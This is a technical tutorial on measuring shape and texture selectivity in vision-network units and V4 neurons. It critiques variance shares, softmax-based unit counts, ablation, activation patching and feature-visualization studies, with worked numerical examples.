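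For each neuron, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its responses to the shapes by the standard deviation of its responses to the textures. A ratio above 1 means that the neuron distinguished more strongly among shapes:

| Ratio of shape SD to texture SD | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Below 0.66 (varied more with texture) | 15 |
| 0.66 to 1.5 | 42 |
| Above 1.5 (varied more with shape) | 44 |

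The neurons formed a continuum rather than two distinct types. Their ratios were spread much more widely than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses between the two kinds of picture, nearly all the ratios fell in the middle band. Forty-two neurons fitted a model of boundary curvature well and 27 fitted a model of texture properties such as coarseness, but only six fitted both.

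In a further test of 43 neurons, the researchers used a grid of three shapes by ten textures and calculated the shape and texture shares with the formulas above. Some neurons responded mostly to shape, some mostly to texture and some to both. One neuron preferred fine textures, but only inside its preferred shape, much like the unit in grid B.

The multiplicative prediction fitted slightly better than the additive one, with median correlations of 0.91 and 0.86. This small gap is weak evidence for multiplication because the two models often give similar predictions. In grid A, for example, the effects are exactly additive, but the multiplicative prediction still has a correlation of 0.96 with the activations. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy conclude that tuning for shape and texture is largely separable, and either model would support that conclusion.

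The sizes of the shares need more caution because the researchers chose two of the three shapes separately for each neuron, one that had drawn a strong response and one that had drawn a weak response. The third shape was always a circle, and the ten textures were the same for every neuron. Choosing the shapes this way makes the shape share larger than it would be with three shapes picked at random. That suited a test of whether preferences survive a change in the other property, but a tester who copied the method for a network unit would overstate the unit's dependence on shape.

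### An index from −1 to 1

A ratio of standard deviations becomes unstable when the lower number is close to zero. If a unit's SD is 0.30 for shapes and 0.01 for textures, the ratio is 30. If the texture SD is 0.02 instead, the ratio halves to 15, although the unit has hardly changed. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* avoids this with the index

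(SD_shape − SD_texture)/(SD_shape + SD_texture).

The index runs from −1, when only texture changes the response, to 1, when only shape does. For the same two cases, it is 0.94 and 0.88. The band from 0.66 to 1.5 in the V4 recordings corresponds to an index of about −0.2 to 0.2.

The study also applied the index to its "digital twins" of V4, which gave predictions for 3,048 small patches of cortex with about 100 neurons each. A patch that mixes shape neurons with texture neurons can appear to prefer neither, so these scores are weaker evidence about single units than the recordings are. The researchers used separate sets of shapes and textures, not a grid.

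The average index was 0.18, but it is unclear whether this indicates a bias towards shape or texture. A positive value means more variation with shape according to the formula, yet the researchers describe the result as a mild bias towards texture. They may have reversed the sign when plotting, because the plotted values had a correlation of 0.83 with another index in which positive values mean texture. That index compares average responses instead of their spread, and its mean of −0.15 indicates a bias towards shape. If the sign was reversed, the patches responded more strongly to shapes on average but distinguished more among textures. A report on a single unit should therefore give both standard deviations and both averages along with the index.

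The index also leaves out the interaction between shape and texture, because it is calculated from the row and column averages. It is 0 for grid B, the same as for a unit that responds equally to shape and texture and adds the two responses.

### How the choice of pictures sets the score

Both the index and the variance shares depend on how varied each set of pictures is. The row and column averages of grid A give an index of 0.21. Suppose the tester replaces the car and the teapot with a wolf and a fox, and the unit responds to each with 8 for fur and 5 for each of the other two textures. Shape's share falls from 70% to 10%, texture's rises from 30% to 90%, and the index becomes −0.50. The unit is the same and still gains 3 from fur. The scores changed because a wolf and a fox look more like a dog than a car and a teapot do.

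No neutral scale exists for comparing how varied a set of shapes is with how varied a set of textures is, so a score of "70% shape" applies only to the shapes and textures tested. The score is more useful if the tester draws both sets at random from a stated source, such as the ImageNet classes, before recording any responses. As with a morph series, running the same grid on other units in the layer helps show whether a high score comes from the pictures rather than the unit.

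As a check of this kind, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy fitted a simple network of edge filters to each neuron's responses to shapes, then used the network to predict how widely the responses to textures would spread. For most neurons, the predicted spreads were similar for shapes and textures, which suggests that differences in edge direction and fine detail between the two sets did not create the continuum. But the fitted models predicted the actual texture responses very badly, with a median correlation of 0.02, so the check excludes only a simple explanation.

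The number of pictures matters more when a tester compares the best shape with the best texture. The highest of 225 responses will usually exceed the highest of 84 even if both come from the same distribution. The researchers corrected for this by reshuffling the responses 10,000 times, and still found 52 neurons that responded significantly more to their best shape and 19 that responded significantly more to their best texture.

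### How certain the shares are

Repeating the recording adds no information, because the same picture always gives the same activation. The uncertainty comes from the choice of pictures. In grid A, the high score for shape depends on the dog. Removing it leaves activations of 4, 1 and 1 for the car and 5, 2 and 2 for the teapot, and shape's share drops from 70% to 11%.

Bootstrap resampling measures this sensitivity. The program draws a new list of shapes at random from the original list, allowing repeats, does the same for textures, and recalculates the shares for the resulting grid. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for each share. The program has to draw whole rows and columns because cells in the same row share a shape and so are not independent. With only three shapes, one round in nine draws the same shape three times, which leaves no shape variation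 to measure. This makes a 3 × 3 grid too small for real experiments, though it works as an example.

Chance also produces shares above zero. If the nine activations in a 3 × 3 grid are unrelated to shape or texture, the expected split is 25% shape, 25% texture and 50% interaction. Grid B has this same split, and shuffling its cells never changes it because only one cell is above zero. The shares therefore can't show whether the unit detects furry dogs or reacted to some accident in one picture. Testing several different pictures for each cell, with new dogs and new samples of fur, would distinguish these possibilities. In a 20 × 20 grid, chance gives shape and texture only about 5% each, so a shape share of 30% would be well above chance.

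To test for a shape effect, the tester can shuffle the activations among the shapes separately within each texture and count how often the shuffled grid's shape share is at least as large as the real grid's. For grid A this happens in 6 of the 216 possible arrangements, which gives a p-value of 0.028, the lowest possible for a 3 × 3 grid.

If a tester screens 1,000 units with no shape preference at a threshold of p < 0.01, about ten will pass by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits such errors. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than k × 0.05/1,000, and accepts that unit and all those ranked before it. At rank 40, the cutoff is 0.002. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted units should be false positives if the units' results are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

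The number of pictures in a test can change how many units count as selective. Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of 37,632 units in an object-recognition network responded selectively to the number of items in a picture. They used 336 pictures, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three drawing styles. A unit passed if number had a significant effect at p < 0.01 while style and the interaction did not. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more pictures. About 2% of units passed with 20 pictures per combination, and none passed with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8% passed with the original number of pictures. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number-selective units were a product of too small a sample.

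Their results show that the count was unreliable, but not that the units failed to respond to number. Chance alone would make about 376 units pass the test for number, far fewer than the 3,601 reported. The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of pictures grows, because even a tiny effect of style eventually becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats the units in untrained networks as a real effect. The original team still described its finding as robust in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021).

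Defining a shape unit as one with a significant effect of shape and no significant effect of texture has the same problem. A unit with 95% shape and 1% texture could pass on a small grid and fail on a large one. A rule about the size of the shares, such as at least 60% shape and at most 10% texture, doesn't become stricter as the tester adds pictures. The unit with the highest shape share among thousands will still have benefited from luck, so the tester should measure it again on shapes and textures that weren't used to choose it.

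## Counting shape and texture units in a whole layer

A tester may want to know how many units in a layer respond to shape and how many to texture. Islam and colleagues reported in 2021 that in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 349 of 2,048 units encode shape and 692 encode texture. Other researchers have since applied the method to hundreds of networks. It ranks networks sensibly, but its results are not counts of units, and it would give a sizeable number of shape units even for a layer that does not respond to shape.

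### From image pairs to unit numbers

Islam and colleagues started with photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and a mask for every object. They used style transfer to repaint each photograph in the same five textures, then paired the resulting images. A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different classes in the same texture.

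For each unit, they compared its activations a for the first picture of every pair with its activations b for the second:

ρ = Cov(a, b)/√(Var(a) · Var(b)).

A unit that responds to dog shapes activates strongly for both versions of a dog and weakly for both versions of a bus, so its correlation over shape pairs is high. A unit that responds to brickwork has a high correlation over texture pairs. The researchers use a lower bound to justify substituting correlation for mutual information, the amount that one activation reveals about the other. If the activations follow a bell curve, the mutual information is at least −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation.

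The last step turns the correlations into unit numbers. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, describe it as follows. The shape score is the average shape correlation over all the units in the layer, and the texture score is the average texture correlation. A third category, the residual, stands for everything else and has a fixed score of 1. A function called a softmax then divides the layer among the three:

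shape's share = exp(s_shape)/[exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(1)],

and likewise for texture. Multiplying a share by the number of units and rounding down gives the reported figure. At no point does the tester decide whether any particular unit responds to shape.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) originally developed the method in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They were translating a layer's activations into separate blocks of numbers, one per concept, and needed a rule for the size of each block. They tried the rule on coloured handwritten digits, using two networks with 64 numbers in the chosen layer. For a network trained to reproduce the picture, including its colour, the rule assigned 12 numbers to the digit and 19 to the colour. For a network trained only to name the digit, it assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour.

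### The reported numbers

Islam and colleagues first checked the method on BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that its receptive fields never exceed 9, 17 or 33 pixels. It computes class scores for each small patch and averages them over the picture, so it can't use the outline of a large object. These are the figures for the last stage, which has 2,048 units in every case:

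| Network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet-17 | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary pictures, then ordinary only | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-50, stylised pictures only | 536 | 477 |

As expected, networks with wider receptive fields, more layers or training on stylised pictures have more shape units and fewer texture units. But 276 shape units is surprisingly many for a network whose receptive fields are only 9 pixels wide.

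In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the reported share of shape units rose slowly from 12.5% in the first stage to 14.1%, 14.6%, 15.3% and 17.0% in the later ones. Training on stylised pictures hardly changed the share in the first three stages but raised it to 26.2% in the last. In AlexNet, the share rose to 21.7% at the end of the convolutional layers and then fell to 18.0% in the seventh layer, so the last layers of a network don't always have the most shape units.

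Islam and colleagues also checked their texture figures against those from network dissection, which, unlike the correlation method, counts individual units. Network dissection marks where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and measures how well those places overlap with regions that people have labelled with a concept. It found 499 texture units in ResNet-50, compared with 692 from the correlation method. Both methods gave BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 more texture units than ResNet-50, but only one gave BagNet-9 more than BagNet-17. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the residual's score, but argue that comparisons between networks are still valid.

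### Reading silhouettes out of the activations

A count doesn't show how much of an object's shape the units carry together. To measure this, Islam and colleagues froze the network and trained a small read-out on its activations, with one or three convolutional layers. One read-out had to mark the object's silhouette, and another had to label every pixel with the right class. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the categories. With a one-layer read-out on ResNet-50, the scores were:

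| Activations used | Silhouette | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| Stage 2 | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| Stage 3 | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| Stage 4 | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| Stage 5 | 70.6% | 50.9% |
| Stages 2 to 5 together | 77.3% | 53.7% |
| Last stage, random weights | 48.0% | 6.1% |
| Last stage, whole network trained for the task | 80.2% | 62.7% |

The later stages clearly carry enough information to draw a good silhouette, although nobody trained the network to do so. The researchers also see a surprising amount of shape information in the first three stages. The evidence is weak for the first stage, which scores lower than the last stage of a network with random weights (48.0%).

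A read-out can produce a good silhouette even if no unit responds to outlines. It only has to classify each location as object or background, and a difference in texture, such as fur against grass, is enough for that. When the researchers tested the read-outs on stylised pictures, the ImageNet-trained network's silhouette score fell to 45.7%, while the network trained on stylised pictures reached 60.3%. Stylising removes the texture difference between fur and grass, so the drop is consistent with the first network's silhouettes depending partly on texture, though the unfamiliar style may also have contributed.

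Next, the researchers ranked the units by mutual information over shape pairs and over texture pairs. They kept only the top few per cent of one list and trained a new read-out on those units. In the ImageNet-trained network, the read-out produced better silhouettes from the texture units than from the shape units. The reverse was true in the network trained on stylised pictures. This suggests that the rankings pick out units that matter differently in the two networks. The ImageNet result also confirms that silhouette scores don't measure shape alone.

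In the opposite test, they set the top units to zero without retraining the read-out. Each cell gives the silhouette score, then the score for the class of each pixel:

| Units removed | ImageNet training | Stylised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6%, 50.9% | 76.4%, 53.7% |
| Top 300 for shape | 61.6%, 38.0% | 58.6%, 25.8% |
| Top 300 for texture | 66.3%, 37.6% | 55.0%, 27.9% |
| Top 300 for the residual | 62.9%, 40.0% | 62.3%, 30.1% |

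Islam and colleagues conclude that the network trained on stylised pictures relies more on its shape units, because removing them lowered its class score by 27.9 points, compared with 12.9 for the other network. But removing texture or residual units also harmed its performance about twice as much as the other network's, so it may be more fragile in general. Removing texture units also damaged its silhouettes more than removing shape units did. The two networks seem to have had different read-outs too, since the starting scores for the first match those of a one-layer read-out elsewhere in the study, and those for the second match a three-layer one. The keep test is therefore better evidence that the rankings are meaningful.

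### The same measure on 624 models

Oliveira and colleagues applied the measure to 624 ImageNet-trained models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the layer before each model's class scores, they divided the shape number by the sum of the shape and texture numbers. This ratio ranged from about 35% to 55% and had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias on cue-conflict images.

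A correlation of 0.66 means that either measure accounts for about 44% of the variation in the other. This supports using the unit numbers to rank models, because one measure is based on activations and the other on the models' answers, and the two used different pictures. The support isn't fully independent, since both sets of pictures came from style transfer and share its side effects. The models aren't independent either, because 89 were ResNets and 42 belonged to one other family. The relations among accuracy, shape bias and the unit ratio also varied considerably between families.

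### Why the numbers are not counts

The exact formula is uncertain, because the one in the original papers can't have produced their published figures. Esser and colleagues give each concept's score as the sum of the correlations over all units, not the average, and the residual's score as the number of units. Islam and colleagues describe the same sum. With these scores, a concept in a layer of 2,048 units would need an average correlation above 0.996 for the softmax to assign it even one unit, and the residual would take nearly all the rest.

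The code that Esser and Rombach (2020) released with the paper instead adds up the covariances of all the units, divides by the sum of their variances, and gives the residual a score of 1. The result is an average that gives more weight to units with more variable activations. Oliveira and colleagues describe a similar version that uses a plain average and also gives the residual a score of 1.

None of these papers calculates what that version gives for a layer that ignores shape. A unit in such a layer might output 5 for fur and 0 for each of the other four textures, whatever the object. Its average is 1, so its deviations are 4 for fur and −1 for each of the others, and its variance is (16 + 4)/5 = 4. The two images in a shape pair always have different textures, which gives 20 ordered combinations. The product of the two deviations is −4 in the 8 combinations that include fur and 1 in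 the other 12. The covariance is the average of these products, (−32 + 12)/20 = −1, so the correlation is −1/4.

The result is the same for any unit driven only by texture. Its five deviations from the mean add up to zero, so their products over all 25 ordered pairs of textures also add up to zero. The five pairs that match a texture with itself contribute five times the variance. The other 20 must cancel that total, so their average is minus a quarter of the variance. A high activation for the first picture makes a lower one slightly more likely for the second, because the texture can't repeat.

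Over texture pairs, the same unit has a correlation of 1. A layer made up entirely of such units therefore has scores of −0.25 for shape, 1 for texture and 1 for the residual:

shape's share = e^(−0.25)/(e^(−0.25) + e + e) = 0.779/6.215 = 12.5%.

Texture gets 43.7% of the units before rounding. The first stage of ResNet-50 has 64 units, so rounding down gives 8 shape units and 27 texture units, or 12.5% and 42.2%. These figures match those that Islam and colleagues report for that stage under all three kinds of training, so the 12.5% is no evidence that an eighth of the units encode shape. The match doesn't prove that the first stage encodes no shape information either, because rounding hides small differences. With 64 units, average shape correlations from −0.25 to about −0.19 could give the same result.

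Two other hypothetical layers show that the method's estimates are far from real counts. If every unit gave an unrelated random number for each picture, both correlations would be about zero, and the method would assign 1/(1 + 1 + e), or 21.2%, of the units to shape. In a layer of 2,048 units, that is 434 "shape units", more than the 349 estimated for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. If every unit responded only to shape, the scores would be 1 for shape and about 0 for texture, but the method would call only about 42% of the units shape units.

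The original digit experiment has the same problem. The rule assigned 22 of the digit-naming network's 64 numbers to digit and 11 to colour, which implies that the network's colour correlation was close to zero. Esser and colleagues also describe the network as almost unaffected by colour. Assigning 11 numbers to colour anyway does no harm when the aim is to make room for a concept, but it is misleading as a count.

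### Recovering the share of variance

The softmax can be undone, because the residual's score is known. If the reported numbers for shape and the residual are N_s and N_r, then

ρ_s = 1 + ln(N_s/N_r).

For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the residual is 2,048 − 349 − 692 = 1,007 units, and ρ_s = 1 + ln(349/1,007) = −0.06. The average shape correlation can be slightly negative because the lowest possible value for five textures is −0.25.

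A more readable quantity is the share of a unit's variance that comes from the photograph's average across textures, as in a grid of shapes and textures. Call this share S. The remaining 1 − S is variation among the five versions of the same photograph. The first part is identical for both pictures in a shape pair, so it adds S to the correlation. The second part behaves like the fur unit's activations and adds −(1 − S)/4. Therefore

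ρ_s = S − (1 − S)/4, and S = (4ρ_s + 1)/5.

A correlation of −0.25 gives a share of 0, and a correlation of 1 gives a share of 1. Because the formula is a straight line, the average correlation gives the average share over the layer. Applied to the reported numbers, it yields:

| Network | Reported shape units | Shape correlation | Texture correlation | Shape's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
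| BagNet-9 | 276 | −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, both kinds, then ordinary only | 376 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, stylised only | 536 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The ranking stays the same, apart from near-ties such as ResNet-152, which also has a share of 0.19, but the sizes of the differences change. By the reported numbers, ResNet-50 has about one and a half times as many shape units when trained on stylised pictures as when trained on ImageNet, whereas shape's share of the variance is about three times as large. BagNet-9 has 276 reported shape units but a shape share of only 0.03, which is far more believable for a network with 9-pixel receptive fields. The shares for the five stages of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 are roughly 0, 0.06, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15, although rounding makes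 the first two uncertain.

These figures assume that the score is an average with the residual fixed at 1, which the papers don't state consistently. They also assume that all combinations of two different textures are equally common among the shape pairs, and that every photograph appears in all five textures. If the researchers weighted the units by their variance, as in Esser and Rombach's code, the result is shape's share of the layer's total variance instead of the average share per unit.

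"Shape" also covers everything else that stays the same when a program repaints a photograph, such as the object's size and position and the layout of the background. A unit that responds to a busy upper-left area would therefore add to the shape share. Background texture can also inflate the texture share if the method averages each channel over the whole picture. A share of 0.15 therefore applies to these stylised pictures, and the share for photographs may be quite different.

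### A trade-off that is partly built in

Among the 624 models, those with more shape units had fewer texture units. Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 and a slope of about −1, so each extra shape unit went with about one fewer texture unit. They interpret this as competition in which models discard texture information in favour of shape as they become more accurate.

Much of this pattern arises because the three shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. For example, the reported number of texture units in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 would fall from 692 to 638 if its shape correlation rose from −0.06 to 0.34, even if its texture correlation stayed at 0.62.

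The correlations also trade off against each other before the softmax, because shape, texture and their interaction divide a single total variance. If shape and texture together account for 70% of it, raising shape from 10% to 50% moves the reported shape share from 16% to 27% and the texture share from 34% to 23%. The slope of texture share against shape share is close to −1, and the residual stays near 50%. Oliveira and colleagues found residuals of 50–55%, which they interpreted as a sign that the remaining knowledge stays constant. However, that 5-point range corresponds to a combined share of variance for shape and texture of anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

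The finding shows that the models differ more in the balance between shape and texture than in their combined share. If they had varied mainly in the combined share, the points would have strayed far from the line. But the accurate models didn't necessarily lose texture information. If a unit's variance from texture stays at 3 while its variance from shape grows from 1 to 3, texture's share drops from 75% to 50%, but the unit still distinguishes the textures as strongly as before.

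In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) tracked the shape and texture shares while they trained a ResNet-18 with some deliberately wrong labels. The network's error on new pictures fell, rose and fell again. During the first fall, the error had a correlation of 0.898 with the shape share and −0.829 with the texture share. Over the first fall and the rise together, the correlations were 0.778 and −0.778. The researchers average the sizes of the two correlations into one score of how closely error and bias move together. But when one share falls by about as much as the other rises, the second correlation adds little evidence to the first.

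### Counting units with a threshold

An actual count requires classifying each unit. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), including several researchers from the shape study, did this for video networks in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They used pairs of videos that shared either static content, such as colour and texture, or dynamic content, such as motion. Besides using the softmax, they counted a unit as static if only its static correlation exceeded 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic correlation did, joint if both did, and residual if neither did.

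The two methods gave very different results for the same network. In SlowOnly, a model trained on a large collection of human actions, the softmax assigned 21.4% of the last layer to dynamic content. The threshold found only static and joint units in that layer, and none that were dynamic alone. The softmax result came from units that also responded to static content, but an average over the layer can't show that overlap.

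The 0.5 threshold wouldn't work for the shape and texture pairs. With five textures, shape accounts for 60% of the variance at a shape correlation of 0.5, and texture accounts for roughly 50% at a texture correlation of 0.5. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no unit can pass both tests and the joint category would always be empty. It is better to set the limits as shares of variance, such as at least 30% for each. A unit then counts as joint if its shape correlation is at least 0.125 and its texture correlation is at least about 0.3. The tester should repeat the count with other limits, because many units may lie close to any one limit.

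## What a response shows about what the network has learned and uses

A dog unit may respond to silhouettes, keep responding when the texture changes, and stop responding when the dog's parts are rearranged. These results don't show that training produced the tuning, or that the network uses the unit to classify an image as a dog. Testing either claim requires changing the network as well as the images.

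### The same network with random weights

A filter with random weights still gives a higher sum for some shapes than for others, so an untrained network contains units that look tuned. To control for this, the tester runs the same pictures and scoring on the same architecture with random weights. Pospisil and colleagues found that 14% of units in an untrained AlexNet resembled V4 neurons. At that rate, a layer of 256 channels would contain about 36 such units.

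Even selectivity for faces can arise without training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found units in randomly initialised networks that responded more to faces than to other objects. A simple classifier could detect faces from these units' activations. Other units in the untrained networks preferred various non-face objects. The face-selective units may arise because faces seen from the front share a coarse layout of light and dark, which some random filters will happen to match.

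No unit in a random network corresponds to unit 47 of the trained one, so the tester has to compare groups of units. If unit 47 had the highest shape share in its layer, the fair comparison is with the highest share in the same layer of each random copy. Comparing it with the average random unit would be too easy a test, because the tester chose unit 47 for its high score. Suppose the tester makes 20 random copies and unit 47 has a higher shape share than the best unit in every copy. If training made no difference, this would happen about 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time.

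Shuffling the trained weights within each layer gives a stricter control. The shuffled network has the same weight values as the trained one in a different arrangement, so a few unusually large weights can't explain a difference between the two.

If a unit passes these controls, its tuning comes from training, though not necessarily from the shapes in the training pictures. To check whether those shapes matter, the tester can train the same architecture on pictures in which the outline no longer predicts the label. A unit that fails the controls may still be useful to the network, because training can leave an accidental filter in place and adjust later layers to use its output.

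### Recording the prediction beside the activation

The cheapest evidence about use is the class score for each edited picture, recorded along with the unit's activation. The score is more informative than the probability, which can stay near 100% while the score falls a long way. Suppose the results for a photograph of a beagle are:

| Picture | Unit's activation | Beagle score |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 8.5 | 14 |
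| Brick in place of fur | 6.9 | 8 |
| Parts rearranged | 1.5 | 13 |

Rearranging the dog's parts nearly eliminates the unit's response but hardly changes the network's beagle score. Replacing the fur with brick texture greatly lowers the score but hardly changes the unit's response. This unit is sensitive to the arrangement of the dog's parts, but the network seems to recognise the beagle mostly by its fur.

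If the activation and the score had fallen together, the evidence would be weaker, because one edit can lower both through separate routes. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the tester can calculate the unit's contribution directly. The network averages each channel over the picture and computes the score for class c as

score_c = b_c + Σᵢ w_cᵢ āᵢ,

where āᵢ is the average activation of unit i, w_cᵢ is its weight for the class, and b_c is a constant. Suppose the unit's average is 1.4 and its weights are 0.30 for "beagle" and 0.25 for "basset hound". It adds 0.42 to one score and 0.35 to the other, so it raises the beagle's lead over the basset by only 0.07. The network uses this unit to tell dogs from buses but hardly at all to tell these two breeds apart. For units in earlier layers, the tester has to intervene.

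### Removing a selective unit

The result of an ablation can depend on whether the tester sets the unit to zero or to its average. If a unit outputs 5 for nearly every photograph, later layers have adapted to that 5, so setting the unit to zero could disrupt them even though the unit carries almost no information. Setting it to its average avoids this problem.

An early large test of whether selective units matter more found that they don't. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity as

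(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. Averages of 6 and 2 give 0.5. The researchers then removed units from several networks, including one trained on ImageNet, and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but they also looked at each class separately. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy, yet it could severely reduce accuracy on a few classes, and selectivity did help predict that damage. Overall accuracy hides the effect because a fall of 30 percentage points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.08 percentage points.

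Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, which the researchers ranked by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50% on this two-way task:

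| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units, which included detectors for snow and mountain tops, reduced accuracy on the ski-resort class to 64.0%. The network therefore relies on a small group of units to recognize ski resorts, and those units contribute little to recognizing most other classes.

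The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much removing it reduces overall accuracy. Bau and colleagues chose units whose removal most reduced accuracy on one class, then measured accuracy on that class. Because they ranked units by damage rather than selectivity, their result doesn't show that selective units matter more than unselective ones.

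In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered class selectivity. In one small ResNet, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, but in every network they tested, accuracy fell quickly as they raised selectivity. A network trained normally may depend on its selective units, even if another network could do the same task without such units.

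All these studies measured selectivity for classes. A snow detector could be responding to a white surface, a fine texture or the outline of a slope, and ablation can't distinguish among these. For the dog unit, the tester should measure the damage separately for each dog breed, then remove other units with similar average activations for comparison. The removal tests by Islam and colleagues showed that some networks are damaged more than others, whichever units are removed.

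### Exchanging activations between two pictures

Activation patching can show which part of a unit's response the network uses. Ablation can't, because it removes everything the unit contributes. In activation patching, the tester runs the network on two pictures that differ in one property, saves the unit's activation map from the first, and substitutes it for the unit's map while the network processes the second. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

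The result is the share of the difference in score that the exchanged unit accounts for:

f = (y_exchanged − y_second)/(y_first − y_second),

where each y is the score for the same class. The beagle scored 14 with fur and 8 with brick. If putting the unit's map from the furry picture into the brick picture raises the score to 8.3, the unit accounts for 0.3/6, or 5%, of the effect of the fur. The tester can then repeat the exchange with two pictures that have the same fur but different outlines, such as a dog and an armchair. If the unit accounts for 40% of that difference, the network uses its response to outline far more than its response to fur.

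Swapping a unit's activation map between two pictures can have different effects in each direction. Suppose a later unit responds fully when either of two earlier units is active, and both are active for the dog but not for the armchair. Putting one earlier unit's map from the dog into the armchair picture activates the later unit and raises the dog score. Putting that unit's map from the armchair into the dog picture changes nothing, because the other earlier unit is still active. Ablating either earlier unit alone would also change nothing, so the tester might conclude that the network ignores it. Swapping maps in both directions and ablating the two units together would show that either unit can substitute for the other.

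The parts of the object have to be in the same places in both pictures for their maps to be exchanged. A texture swap leaves the dog's ears where they were, so it meets this condition. If the dog or its parts have moved, the exchange puts the response to an ear over empty lawn. Exchanging maps between two nearly identical pictures of a dog is a useful control, since it should barely change the score.

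### How far to trust a constructed image

Many descriptions of units are based on feature visualizations, which are constructed images that seem to show what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether these images help people understand those causes in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

Researchers started with photographs that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1. They made two versions of each, one with a 90-pixel square covered where this reduced the activation most, and one with the square where it reduced the activation least. The 323 participants, recruited online, saw both versions and tried to choose the one that activated the unit more. Some also saw nine visualizations of the unit, some saw nine photographs that strongly activate it, and some had no help.

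People were right 68% of the time with visualizations, about as often with ordinary photographs (66–67%), and 60% of the time with no reference images. Since guessing gives 50%, people would score 68% if they knew the answer in 36% of trials and guessed in the rest. They would score 60% if they knew it in 20%. Always choosing the picture with the main object less covered came close to these scores, at 63%, as did always choosing the one whose covered patch had less contrast.

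The task was hard even for the two lead researchers, who scored 69% with visualizations and 73% with photographs. Results varied greatly between units, and people did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. The square covers an ear's outline and its fur together, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that people could tell a shape unit from a texture unit.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by much of the same team, people judged which of two different photographs activates a unit more. They were right 92% of the time with natural images as references and 82% with visualizations, so visualizations carry information, but less than a handful of photographs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023),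 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks and found none whose units were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, from 2014.

Visualizations can also be wrong, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed by building a network that deceives them. Suppose one unit, F, responds to feathers and another, D, responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed image. Three more units complete the circuit:

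B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph with D = 3 and F = 7, B is ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C is 7, so A outputs 7, the same as the feather unit. For a constructed image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. A program that adjusts pixels to raise A therefore draws a doughnut, even though in photographs A responds only to feathers.

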